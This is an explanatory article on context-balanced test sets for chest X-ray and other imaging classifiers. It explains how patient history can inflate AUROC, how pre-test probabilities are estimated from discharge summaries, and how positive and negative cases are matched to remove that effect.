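# Context-balanced test sets: measuring what a medical imaging model adds to patient history

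## Why a high score may repeat what the patient's history already says

A context-balanced test set is a set of cases for testing a diagnostic imaging model in which the patients' histories don't separate the ill from the healthy. Researchers estimate each patient's probability of disease from history alone, then select or weight cases so that this probability has the same distribution among positive cases (those with the finding in question) and negative ones. They then compare the model's score on this set with its score on ordinary test data. The method addresses a concern about medical imaging models, mainly those for X-rays, that a model can score well partly because images contain traces of who was already likely to be ill, information that a doctor already has after reading the patient's notes.

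### Training, labels and AUROC

Much of the research concerns chest X-rays, because several hospitals have released very large collections of them. A chest X-ray classifier is usually a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes the pixels of an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several findings, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. Training compares these scores with labels attached to the images and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Any pattern in the pixels that predicts the label helps reduce the error, even if a radiologist would not accept it as evidence of disease.

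The labels seldom come from someone re-examining each image. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images from 227,827 examinations at one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016. Software assigned 14 labels to each examination by searching the radiologist's written report for mentions of a finding and sorting them into positive, negative and uncertain. Reports often do not mention a finding. In the training portion, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) is labeled positive in about 4% of examinations and negative in 19%, and roughly three quarters of the reports do not mention it.

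A companion database, MIMIC-IV, covers patients of the same hospital from 2008 to 2019. It includes diagnoses, procedures, medications and discharge summaries, the notes that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Patient identifiers link the two databases, so a researcher can reconstruct what a doctor could have known on the day of an X-ray. Wang, Zhang and Oberst did this in the main study of context balancing, *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025). They kept only X-rays of patients with earlier admissions and counted every label that was not explicitly positive as negative. They split the data by patient so that nobody appeared in both the training set, of about 167,000 images, and the test set, of about 21,000. A standard test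 set consists of held-out cases like these, taken as they occur.

The usual score on such a set is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases that a model flags against the share of negative cases that it flags wrongly, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The area beneath it has a simpler reading, which *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) gives as its definition: the probability that a person with the event has a higher estimate than a person without it. A model with no predictive ability gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In practice, as in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023), one can simply count pairs of patients. With ties counted as half, the formula is:

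AUROC = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (all positive–negative pairs)

AUROC compares one positive with one negative at a time, so it does not depend on how common the disease is. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) chose it for this reason, but noted that it is independent of prevalence only if the score distributions of the positives and the negatives each stay the same. Replacing the negatives with harder ones lowers AUROC, even though the model has not changed.

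### How history gets into the image and the label

Before an image is taken, a doctor usually has some idea of what it will show. *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of step-by-step reasoning about chest X-rays, gives examples in which the stated reason for the examination strongly implies the diagnosis, such as breathlessness after a procedure (collapsed lung) or known heart failure (enlarged heart). "Context" means everything known about a patient before the image, including earlier diagnoses, notes and treatments. The pre-test probability, P(Y = 1 | context), is the probability, estimated from context alone, that the image's label Y for a given finding will be positive.

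Context can be quite informative. Wang and colleagues trained history-only models, which predict the label from earlier discharge summaries without the image. These models reached an AUROC of 0.751 for edema (fluid in the lungs), 0.745 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.712 for pneumothorax, but only 0.592 for pneumonia.

The same history also leaves signs in the image, often ones that have little to do with the disease in question. Surgery leaves wires and clips, heart trouble may leave a pacemaker, and age changes the bones. Neural networks pick up far more of these correlates of context than a person would notice. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained networks on hip X-rays to predict 19 facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures. The networks did better than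 chance on all 19. They identified the scanner model perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and predicted with an AUROC of 0.79 whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. The second result is more troubling, because a priority order presumably means somebody suspected a problem.

The same is true of chest X-rays. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) could predict patients' sex, age and race from the internal image representations of six models trained on paired images and text. They caution that this does not prove the models use such information when they predict disease. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) provides more direct evidence of use. It reports that when a large general-purpose model had to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one of the concepts it relied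 on most was "wiring", which covers pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors.

The patient's history can also affect the label. Radiologists normally know the history when they write a report, so it can shape the wording from which software extracts the label. Fytas and colleagues measured how much this might matter. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without any history, and separately labelled the matching reports without the images. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Across 12 findings, the reports yielded 618 positive labels, and the image-only reading was negative for 245 of them (40%). The senior radiologist attributed many of these mismatches to the difficulty of interpreting signs without the history. For example, a hazy area might be infection, fluid or bleeding, and in ordinary practice the patient's notes help radiologists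 decide which. A model that recovers part of the history from the image can therefore score higher on report-based labels, even where the visible signs alone are inconclusive.

### A worked example with 2,000 patients

Suppose a hospital uses patient histories to sort 2,000 patients into a low-risk group and a high-risk group of 1,000 each. In the low-risk group, 100 patients turn out positive and 900 negative. In the high-risk group, 500 turn out positive and 500 negative. The pre-test probabilities are therefore 10% and 50%.

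Suppose a model has learned nothing about the disease. It infers each patient's risk group from signs such as an old pacemaker or the look of the bones, and it gives everyone in the high-risk group the same high score and everyone in the low-risk group the same low score. The test set has 600 positives and 1,400 negatives, which makes 840,000 pairs of one positive and one negative.

| Positive case from | Negative case from | Pairs | Ranking | Credit |
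|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | Low-risk group | 450,000 | Correct | 450,000 |
| High-risk group | High-risk group | 250,000 | Tied | 125,000 |
| Low-risk group | Low-risk group | 90,000 | Tied | 45,000 |
| Low-risk group | High-risk group | 50,000 | Wrong | 0 |
| **All** | | **840,000** | | **620,000** |

The AUROC is 620,000 ÷ 840,000, or 0.74, which is close to what Wang and colleagues got from discharge summaries for edema and pleural effusion. A reader who saw only the number might take it as a sign of moderate skill at reading X-rays.

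A second model could have the same AUROC of 0.74 while basing its scores only on signs of the disease in the lungs. It would rank a positive above a negative 74% of the time whichever risk groups the two patients came from, so it would still get 0.74 within the high-risk group, where the first model gets 0.50, no better than chance. The first model reaches 0.74 overall because about 60% of the pairs (500,000 of 840,000) compare patients from different risk groups, and knowing the group helps a lot in ranking those pairs. Real models presumably fall somewhere between the two, but we can't tell where from the overall AUROC.

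### Why the clinician gains little

A doctor who has read the patient's notes already knows that the patient belongs to the high-risk group. The first model's high score then adds nothing, because the probability of disease stays at 50%.

A score that repeats the history may even do harm if the doctor takes it for fresh evidence from the image, because the doctor then counts the history twice. The model gives a high score to 500 of the 600 positives (83%) and to 500 of the 1,400 negatives (36%), so on its published record a high score is 2.3 times as common among ill patients. If a patient's history already puts the chance of illness at 50%, multiplying the odds by 2.3 raises the estimate to 70%, though the true figure is still 50%. In the same way, a low score wrongly lowers the estimate for a low-risk patient from 10% to about 3%.

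Badgeley and colleagues simulated this error by using a simple statistical rule in place of a clinician. The rule combined the image model's output with patient data as though the two were independent. It predicted fractures better than the patient data alone, but less well than a model trained on everything together. Real radiologists seem prone to a similar error. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 radiologists and found that access to the clinical history improved their diagnoses. Predictions from an AI model did not on average, even though the model was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues attribute that overlap to the X-ray, which both the radiologist and the model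 have read. A model that also recovers the patient's history from the image would add to the overlap.

This objection applies to a model that gives a supposedly separate opinion to a doctor, who makes the final judgement. Badgeley and colleagues point out that a fully autonomous system can benefit from using facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures, and that it then does not matter whether anyone knows that it uses them. Relying on such facts can still cause problems, and they cite their own earlier work, in which models that used the hospital of origin to detect disease performed inconsistently at new hospitals.

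### The chest drain

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data without being a sign of the disease itself. The best-known example in chest imaging is the chest drain in patients with pneumothorax, a condition in which air escapes into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting the drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is clearly visible on X-rays, and those taken after treatment often still carry the label "pneumothorax".

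Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this problem while reviewing the errors of a standard network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 images. Many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. A radiologist on the team then sorted the test cases by hand. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The network therefore did worse on the more dangerous cases, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a drained one is usually benign. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, the overall figure came mostly from patients whose doctors had already made the diagnosis.

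Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the finding with a network trained and tested on images from a different hospital. The AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. None of the negative cases had a drain, so a model that detected only drains would have scored a perfect 1 in the test with drains. Drains can also distort other comparisons. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a gap in pneumothorax performance between men and women was no longer statistically significant once the test data were balanced for drains.

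Newer models may have the same problem. Sourget and colleagues examined six models, including MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and text together. Five of the six, MedCLIP included, did better on pneumothorax with drains than without, by a measure related to AUROC that takes more account of rare findings. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied where in MedCLIP confidence in a prediction builds up. They froze its image network and attached 17 small classifiers, one after each successive stage of processing and one at the end. The final classifier had an AUROC of 0.839 for pneumothorax overall, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Confidence in the positive cases rose late in the network, which Pedersen and colleagues read as consistent with a shortcut confined to one spot in the image, such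 as a drain.

That reading is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Confidence also rose late for positive cases without drains, and recognition of the collapsed lung itself might look much the same. The small gap of 0.028 isn't directly comparable with the older 0.17, because Pedersen and colleagues sorted the negative cases by drain too, so the presence of a drain can't separate positive from negative cases within either subgroup. The sorting was probably not very reliable, since software supplied the drain labels for the negatives, and of five images that the team checked by eye, three had a drain that the labels missed. With reliable sorting, scores above 0.8 in both subgroups would suggest that MedCLIP picks up much besides the drain.

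### The question a balanced set asks

A radiologist found the problem with drains by noticing them and labeling images one by one. Nobody can do this for every correlate of context, and some may be invisible to a human reader. Balancing on the pre-test probability doesn't require a list of these correlates. If a feature helps the model only because it goes with a history that makes disease more likely, it should stop helping once positives and negatives have equally suspicious histories, provided that the estimate of pre-test probability captures the relevant part of the history.

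A context-balanced test set therefore tests whether the model can tell ill patients from healthy ones when their histories made disease equally likely. For the 2,000 patients, this means comparing positives with negatives in the same risk group. The model that recovers only the group then drops from 0.74 to 0.50, while the model that responds to the lungs stays at 0.74. Published results fall between these extremes or close to one of them. The hip-fracture model of Badgeley and colleagues fell from 0.78 to 0.52 on their most thoroughly balanced set, while the chest X-ray model of Wang and colleagues scored lower on all 13 findings they tested but kept much of its performance on some of them. A related question is how much an image adds to a known history, which requires directly comparing predictions made with and without the image.

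## Estimating pre-test probability from the patient's history

Hospital records don't contain pre-test probabilities, so researchers have to train a history-only model for each finding. Wang and colleagues trained 13 such models. Researchers make the most important decisions before training, when they choose which facts the model may use and set a cutoff time for those facts.

### Choosing what counts as context

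Wang and colleagues used only discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays. A discharge summary covers the patient's complaint, the procedures, the physical examination and the course of the stay, so it holds much of what the next doctor would look up. One patient's summary described a "massive pleural effusion", a chest tube and a procedure to drain the fluid. The history-only model estimated a 92% chance that a later X-ray of that patient would show an effusion. For another patient, who had come in with chest pain and vertigo and had clear lungs, it estimated 0.03%. The labels of the later X-rays agreed with both estimates.

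What a balanced test set measures depends on which context it balances. In their study of hip fractures, Badgeley and colleagues used five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and facts about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, rather than discharge summaries. The patient facts alone predicted fracture about as well as the image model did (AUROC 0.79), and the hospital facts alone did better (0.89). A test set balanced on the patient facts shows whether an image model adds to what a doctor learns by talking to the patient. Balancing on scanner and department as well tests whether the model detects fractures or the hospital's routines, which few doctors would consider evidence.

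The most obvious thing missing from old discharge summaries is the indication, the referring doctor's reason for the X-ray (for example, "evaluate for pneumonia"). Some recent models take it as an input, and their results suggest how informative it is. In *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification*, Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi (2025) built a classifier that combines X-rays with the indication and with vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, taken on arrival at the emergency department. In versions trained without images, the indication alone gave an average AUROC of 0.745 over 26 findings, and vital signs alone gave 0.580.

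Wang and colleagues' 13 history-only models average 0.67. The comparison is loose because the findings and patients differ, but one line written on the day of the exam seems at least as informative as the summaries of all earlier stays. Radiologists normally see that line, so a test set balanced only on old summaries leaves some of what they know about the patient unbalanced.

In *The Impact of Auxiliary Patient Data on Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, Nicolson, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) compared more sources, though for a model that writes reports. They added one source at a time to the images of emergency patients. The reports improved with the data recorded on arrival, the list of medicines the patient was already taking, the indication, and the short clinical history that accompanies the indication. Vital signs measured later in the visit did not help overall, but they did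 help on the 62% of examinations that had them. A source that is informative but often missing could also look useless on average in a history-only model.

Estimating pre-test probability from history requires a rule for missing entries. Badgeley and colleagues had no department on record for about a third of their X-rays. For categorical variables like this one, they made "missing" a separate category. They filled most gaps in numerical variables with the median and estimated missing body mass index from the other variables. Such rules keep patients with incomplete records in the study, but some of the history used is then guessed.

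### Setting the time cut-off

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs include information from after the moment of prediction. It is easy to cause by accident because hospital databases mix information doctors had at the time with information entered later. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, using MIMIC-IV, the same database as Wang and colleagues. Given only the diagnosis codes from a hospital stay, logistic regression, a simple statistical model, predicted death during that stay with an AUROC of 0.976. The codes most predictive of death included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care". Hospitals finalize these codes only after discharge, so doctors could not have used them to predict death during the stay.

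The mistake is common even though the database's documentation warns against it. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same stay, 37 used that stay's codes as inputs. The tutorial *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* adds that the codes have no time stamps and that coders assign them mainly for billing. Ramadan and colleagues point out that even the flag marking a condition as present on admission doesn't solve the problem, because coders add it after assigning the codes.

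Leakage makes the history-only model look too good, as it does for models in most prediction studies, but in context balancing it also distorts the test of the image model. If the history contains the answer, nearly all positives get a high pre-test probability and nearly all negatives a low one, so balancing on that probability amounts to balancing on the label. Few positives then have a comparable negative, and the comparable cases that remain are mostly patients whose records are wrong or unusual.

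The radiologist's report on the image is the worst source, because the label comes from it. Some researchers blank out disease names in reports before feeding them to classifiers. *Fixed-Budget Parameter-Efficient Training with Frozen Encoders Improves Multimodal Chest X-Ray Classification* (2025) gives this example: "No [FINDING] or [FINDING]. Heart size normal." The masking leaves in the word "no" and the description of the heart. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) takes a better approach. It treats the indication as usable because doctors record it before anyone interprets the image, and it uses the report's findings and conclusions only to measure leakage. A search of the indications in its test data found one direct mention of edema and six of pleural effusion.

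Wang and colleagues set a strict cut-off, using only summaries that already existed at the time of the X-ray and nothing from the current admission. This makes leakage very unlikely, but it also leaves out everything that happens during the stay. A patient X-rayed on the first and tenth days gets the same pre-test probability both times, whatever happened in between. If a chest drain is inserted on the third day, it is not part of the context, even though the ward staff know about it. The estimate can reflect drains only indirectly, for example because a patient who has had a collapsed lung is more likely to have another. Balancing a test set on this estimate may therefore do little about the best-known shortcut in chest imaging, in which a model recognises a collapsed lung by the drain used to treat it.

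Nicolson and colleagues, by contrast, used only records from the current emergency visit. They removed every event that occurred after the X-ray and left out the table of diagnoses because it gives the outcome of the visit. This comes closer to what a doctor knows at the time, but it depends on accurate time stamps. A laboratory might analyze a blood sample hours after a nurse draws it, and a doctor can't see the result until then. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when each entry reached the record. They also advise researchers to fix the moment of prediction in advance and to explain why each type of variable was available by then.

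Studies that aim to predict disease early sometimes leave a much longer gap between the records they use and the diagnosis. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, a study of Brazilian health records, excludes everything from the 12 months before the first diagnosis so that the model cannot use tests ordered because a doctor already suspected the disease. Such a gap would defeat the purpose of context balancing, because the pre-test probability should reflect what the doctor knew before the image was taken, including that suspicion.

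Where it is unclear whether an item counts as history or as part of the answer, researchers can train the model with and without it. *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* reports that removing four diagnoses that might reflect the cancer work-up, such as difficulty swallowing and a lump, lowered the best model's C-index (similar to AUROC, but for the time until an event) from 0.916 to 0.882. This suggests that the doubtful items contributed to the prediction but that the model didn't depend on them entirely. Whether to keep them still depends on when doctors knew of them.

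### Linking the records and splitting the patients

The shared patient identifiers make it simple to link X-rays to hospital records. Wang and colleagues matched each X-ray to the patient's hospital stays and their discharge summaries, then discarded every summary written too late to inform the pre-test probability.

Splitting the data by patient matters even more for a history-only model than for an image model, because several X-rays of one patient often share identical summaries. If these X-rays were divided between the training and test sets, the model could recognize the text and repeat the label it had learned. Its probabilities would then separate positives from negatives far better than any doctor could from the same notes. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of patients to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing (167,291, 21,239 and 20,770 images) instead of using the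 database's standard split.

These add up to 209,300 images, or 56% of the full X-ray database. Most of the others presumably belong to patients with no earlier discharge summary on file. The remaining patients have been in hospital before, often more than once, and are probably sicker, with more pacemakers, clips and scars that reveal their history. The results may not hold for first-time patients. If a doctor knows nothing about such a patient, a model that detects signs of old heart surgery may give the doctor new information.

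The records are also incomplete for the patients who remain in the dataset. They come from a single hospital, so they include treatment elsewhere only if a doctor mentioned it. A patient who was treated for heart failure for years at another hospital can look low-risk.

### Training the history-only models

A classifier needs numbers as input, so Wang and colleagues converted the text of the discharge summaries with an encoder, a language model that turns a passage into a long list of numbers such that passages with similar content get similar lists. They tried Mistral, BERT, RoBERTa, BioLinkBERT, PubMedBERT and ClinicalBERT, the last three of which had been trained on biomedical or clinical text. Many summaries are too long for an encoder to process at once, so the team cut them into chunks, encoded each chunk and averaged the results. If a patient had several summaries, they averaged those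 too. An effusion from last month therefore counts for no more than one from years ago, and averaging in many uneventful hospital stays can obscure a single informative one.

They trained ten kinds of simple classifier on these numbers. To compare them, they divided the training and validation patients into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until each part had been tested once. For each finding, they kept the combination of encoder, classifier and settings with the highest average AUROC. Mistral, a general-purpose model, was the best encoder for 12 of the 13 findings, ahead of the specialized medical models. In eight cases the best classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates positives from negatives with a flat boundary.

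They also trained two simpler or more conventional alternatives. A bag-of-words model uses only how often each word occurs, not word order. XGBoost builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table gives the test results for all three, with the Brier skill score for the encoder models.

| Finding | Positive images | AUROC, encoder | AUROC, bag of words | AUROC, XGBoost | Brier skill score, encoder |
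|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion | 3.1% | 0.765 | 0.759 | 0.800 | 0.038 |
| Edema | 11.2% | 0.751 | 0.717 | 0.741 | 0.079 |
| Pleural effusion | 23.0% | 0.745 | 0.734 | 0.751 | 0.132 |
| Pneumothorax | 3.3% | 0.712 | 0.703 | 0.736 | 0.033 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 19.0% | 0.701 | 0.688 | 0.712 | 0.075 |
| Support devices (tubes, pacemakers) | 22.0% | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.074 |
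| Fracture | 1.8% | 0.676 | 0.657 | 0.737 | −0.005 |
| Pleural other (scars, thickening) | 1.1% | 0.654 | 0.577 | 0.704 | 0.008 |
| Consolidation (airless, filled lung) | 4.0% | 0.633 | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.007 |
| Lung opacity | 21.5% | 0.628 | 0.617 | 0.626 | 0.036 |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 18.1% | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.640 | 0.027 |
| Pneumonia | 7.4% | 0.592 | 0.550 | 0.581 | 0.007 |
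| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (wide central chest) | 2.6% | 0.566 | 0.573 | 0.574 | 0.001 |

The percentages give positive images as a share of all positive and negative images in the three parts of the data. The "proportion of positives" that Wang and colleagues report is somewhat higher because it divides the positives by the negatives.

Chronic and recurring conditions are at the top. Cancer that has spread to the lungs does not go away between admissions, and heart failure keeps producing edema and effusions. Pneumonia is near the bottom, which makes sense because it often begins a few days before the X-ray.

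Counting words did nearly as well as using the encoders, with a gap under 0.035 for every finding except pneumonia and "pleural other", so most of the usable signal seems to come from individual words. The most important words for lung lesion were "metastatic", "metastasis" and "metastases". For edema they were "lasix" and "furosemide", two names for a drug that treats excess fluid, along with "failure" and "congestive". For pneumothorax they were "pneumothorax", its abbreviation "ptx", "tube", and "pigtail", a type of drain.

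These lists are a useful but fairly weak check that the model has picked up medical history. Wang and colleagues conclude that clinically meaningful words appear in the top ten for every finding. That's convincing for lung lesion and edema. For fracture, the list includes "rib", "clavicle" and "velcade" (a drug for a cancer that weakens the bones), but also "completing", "18" and two times of day. For "pleural other", it includes "hearing", "crohns" and "paroxetine", an antidepressant. This finding had only 2,225 positive images in the dataset, and much of what the model learned from them may be coincidence.

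XGBoost did better than the encoder models on 8 of the 13 findings, and by a wide margin on fracture (0.737 against 0.676) and "pleural other" (0.704 against 0.654). Wang and colleagues took their pre-test probabilities from the encoder models for every finding. For fracture, at least, XGBoost would have ranked patients by risk better than the model they used for balancing.

### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but pre-test probabilities also need to be well calibrated, which means that among patients with an estimate of 20%, about 20% should turn out positive. Many classifiers don't produce probabilities. A support vector machine, for example, returns a case's signed distance from the decision boundary, which can be negative or greater than 1.

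Wang and colleagues converted such scores by Platt scaling, which passes a score *s* through an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

The constants *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the resulting probabilities to the observed labels. A single curve of this kind does not change the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same. The team used isotonic regression in the first version of the study, which can fit any rising step function instead of one fixed shape. That is more flexible, but it can overfit when positives are rare, and it gives many patients exactly the same probability.

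To check the result, they sorted the test cases by predicted probability, divided them into groups of equal size, and compared the average prediction in each group with the share of positives. The average gap is the adaptive calibration error. It was small for every finding, from 0.002 to 0.026, but a small error can still be large relative to the risk of a rare finding. The error for fracture was 0.006, a third of the average risk of 1.8%. The error for pleural effusion was the largest, at 0.026, but only about a ninth of the average risk.

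The Brier skill score is more revealing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The skill score compares it with the Brier score of a model that gives every patient the same probability, namely the overall share of positives:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the model ÷ Brier score of the constant prediction)

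A perfect model has a skill score of 1, and one that does no better than the constant has a score of 0. In the earlier example, half of the 2,000 patients have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 50%. Predicting these risks gives a Brier score of 0.17, while predicting 30% for everyone gives 0.21. The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.17 ÷ 0.21, or 0.19.

For a well-calibrated model, the skill score also equals the variance of the predicted probabilities divided by π(1 − π), where π is the share of positives. It therefore measures how much the model's estimates vary between patients. For pleural effusion, the score is 0.132, and the estimates typically lie about 15 percentage points from the average of 23%. For pneumonia, the score is 0.007, and the estimates typically lie only about 2 points from the average of 7%, so the model assigns nearly all patients about the same risk.

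The skill score for fracture was slightly negative (−0.005), so the estimates were a little worse than giving every patient the same probability. The model still ranked patients better than chance (AUROC 0.676), but its probabilities were inaccurate. The bag-of-words model for fracture had a lower AUROC (0.657) but a better skill score (0.021). Choosing models by AUROC alone, as Wang and colleagues did, can therefore miss the one with better probabilities. Errors in the probabilities affect balancing by reweighting more than balancing by matching, because reweighting divides by the probabilities, while matching relies mostly on their order.

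### What a weak history-only model leaves unbalanced

Calibration can't make up for missing information. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated, but balancing on its predictions does nothing, because any negative case can then be matched with any positive one.

For an intermediate case, suppose the hospital's records for the 2,000 patients are patchy, and the history-only model puts 30% of each risk group into the wrong group, at the same rate whether or not patients are ill. It predicts "high risk" for 1,000 patients, of whom 380 are positive, and "low risk" for the other 1,000, of whom 220 are positive. Its estimates of 38% and 22% exactly match the rates in these two groups, but its AUROC is only 0.60, about the same as for pneumonia in the real data, and its skill score is 0.03.

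Pairing each of the 600 positives with a negative from the same predicted group makes the two sides look balanced, because 380 patients on each side have an estimate of 38% and 220 have an estimate of 22%. But 500 of the positives (83%) belong to the true high-risk group, compared with about 257 of the chosen negatives (43%). The image model that recovers only the true risk group therefore gets an AUROC of about 0.70 on this set, down from 0.74, whereas complete balancing would bring it to 0.50. A researcher who saw the small drop might wrongly conclude that the model hardly used the history, even though it relied entirely on it.

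A small drop for pneumonia or fracture is therefore hard to interpret, probably for different reasons. All three methods did poorly on pneumonia, with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.59, so the old summaries probably contain little that predicts it. Evidence of pneumonia, such as a fever, a cough or a request to look for it, comes from the current visit, which the cut-off excludes. A better classifier is unlikely to help much with pneumonia, but a wider context might. For fracture, XGBoost's AUROC of 0.737 suggests that the patients' records contain useful information and that the chosen model missed some of it.

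## Balancing by matching positive and negative cases

Once every test image has a pre-test probability, the most direct way to balance the set is to pair each positive case with a negative case whose history made the finding about equally likely, then discard the unpaired negatives. The remaining pairs form the matched set.

### Finding the pairs

Wang and colleagues match separately for each of their 13 findings, since an image that is positive for edema may be negative for fracture. The procedure has four steps:

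1. Separate the test images into positives and negatives for the finding.
2. For every possible pair of a positive *i* and a negative *j*, compute the cost |p_i − p_j|, the absolute difference between their pre-test probabilities.
3. Find the one-to-one assignment of negatives to positives with the smallest total cost.
4. Keep the images in these pairs and discard the rest.

For the third step, Wang and colleagues used SciPy, a free Python library, to run the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for problems such as assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. A simpler rule, pairing each positive in turn with the nearest remaining negative, can do worse. Suppose two positives have probabilities of 40% and 50%, and two negatives have 46% and 20%. The simpler rule pairs 40% with 46% and then 50% with 20%, for a total difference of 36 points. The best assignment pairs 40% with 20%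 and 50% with 46%, for a total of 24.

In the example of 2,000 patients, the cost is zero for two patients from the same risk group and 40 points for two from different groups. The algorithm can bring the total cost down to zero:

| Set | Low-risk positives | High-risk positives | Low-risk negatives | High-risk negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 500 | 900 | 500 |
| Matched | 100 | 500 | 100 | 500 |

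Matching keeps all 600 positives and every high-risk negative but removes 800 of the 900 low-risk negatives. The pairs are used only to select cases. AUROC still compares every positive with every negative in the matched set, for a total of 360,000 comparisons. The model that recovers only the risk group ranks 50,000 of them correctly and 50,000 wrongly, and ties on the other 260,000, so its AUROC is 0.50.

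### Checking the balance

Researchers check the matching by running the history-only model on the matched set, where its AUROC should be about 0.5. Brain-imaging researchers use a similar check for confounds, which are variables that are correlated with both the label and the image but are not themselves of interest. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) wanted to predict people's sex from brain scans without relying on brain size. They first tried to predict sex from brain size alone and got scores of about 0.8, where chance was 0.5. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* applies the check after balancing as well, testing whether sex and recruitment site alone still predict drinking.

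An AUROC of 0.5 does not guarantee balance. If half the positives have a pre-test probability of 10%, the other half have 50%, and all the negatives have 30%, the history-only model scores exactly 0.5, even though the two distributions don't overlap. Comparing the distributions directly would reveal this mismatch. Testing the matched set with a second history-only model that wasn't used for the matching makes the check stricter. For fracture, the stronger XGBoost model would be a good choice. If it still scored well above 0.5, the matching would have left part of the history unbalanced.

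The balance also has to hold in the exact set of cases that researchers score. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) gives an extreme example from brain imaging. The experiment balanced the order of its trials across the whole dataset, but the analysis repeatedly trained a classifier on all scanning runs except one and tested it on the one left out. Removing a run left the remaining data with the opposite imbalance, so the classifier learned the reverse of the pattern in the test run. Its accuracy was 0%, although the data contained no real effect. Similarly, a test set that is matched as a whole may be unbalanced among men or women, so reporting their results separately requires a balance check in each group.

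### When there is no close partner

In the example, every high-risk positive could be matched to a negative because exactly half of the high-risk group was negative. If the probabilities are well calibrated, patients with a pre-test probability *p* include p ÷ (1 − p) positives for every negative. Above 50%, positives outnumber negatives, so one-to-one matching leaves some positives unmatched.

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 high-risk patients were positive instead of 500. That would leave only 400 high-risk negatives, so the algorithm would pair the other 200 high-risk positives with low-risk negatives, whose risk is 50 points lower. The history-only model would score 0.64 on this "matched" set, down from 0.77 on the standard set but still well above 0.5.

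The usual remedy is to set a maximum allowed difference, called a caliper. A caliper of 5 points, for example, excludes the 200 positives without a close partner and returns the history-only model's AUROC to 0.5. The result then doesn't cover those 200 patients, whose illness was the most predictable, so researchers should report how many positives they excluded.

Wang and colleagues do not appear to have set a caliper or reported how the history-only models score on the matched sets. This probably matters little for rare findings, where few estimates come near 50%. It could matter for pleural effusion, where one patient had an estimate of 92%. If the model is calibrated, patients with that estimate would include 11 or 12 positives for every negative.

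A caliper in percentage points also works better for some findings than others. Patients at 41% and 43% have similar risks, but a patient at 3% has three times the risk of one at 1%. For fracture, where the average risk is 1.8%, a two-point caliper would allow almost any pair. Measuring the difference in log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), avoids this problem because pairs with the same odds ratio are then the same distance apart.

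Another way to deal with a shortage is to match with replacement, which lets one negative be paired with several positives. This keeps more positives and makes the Hungarian algorithm unnecessary, because each positive can be matched to its nearest negative. But a few high-risk negatives may count many times, and one mislabeled image among them can then noticeably change the result. Wang and colleagues matched without replacement.

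For rare findings, the shortage is of positive cases. If the test set has the same share of positives as the whole dataset, it contains about 220 images positive for "pleural other". A one-to-one matched set would have about 440 images, or 2% of the test set. Matching each positive to three or four negatives would make the estimate steadier, if enough close matches exist.

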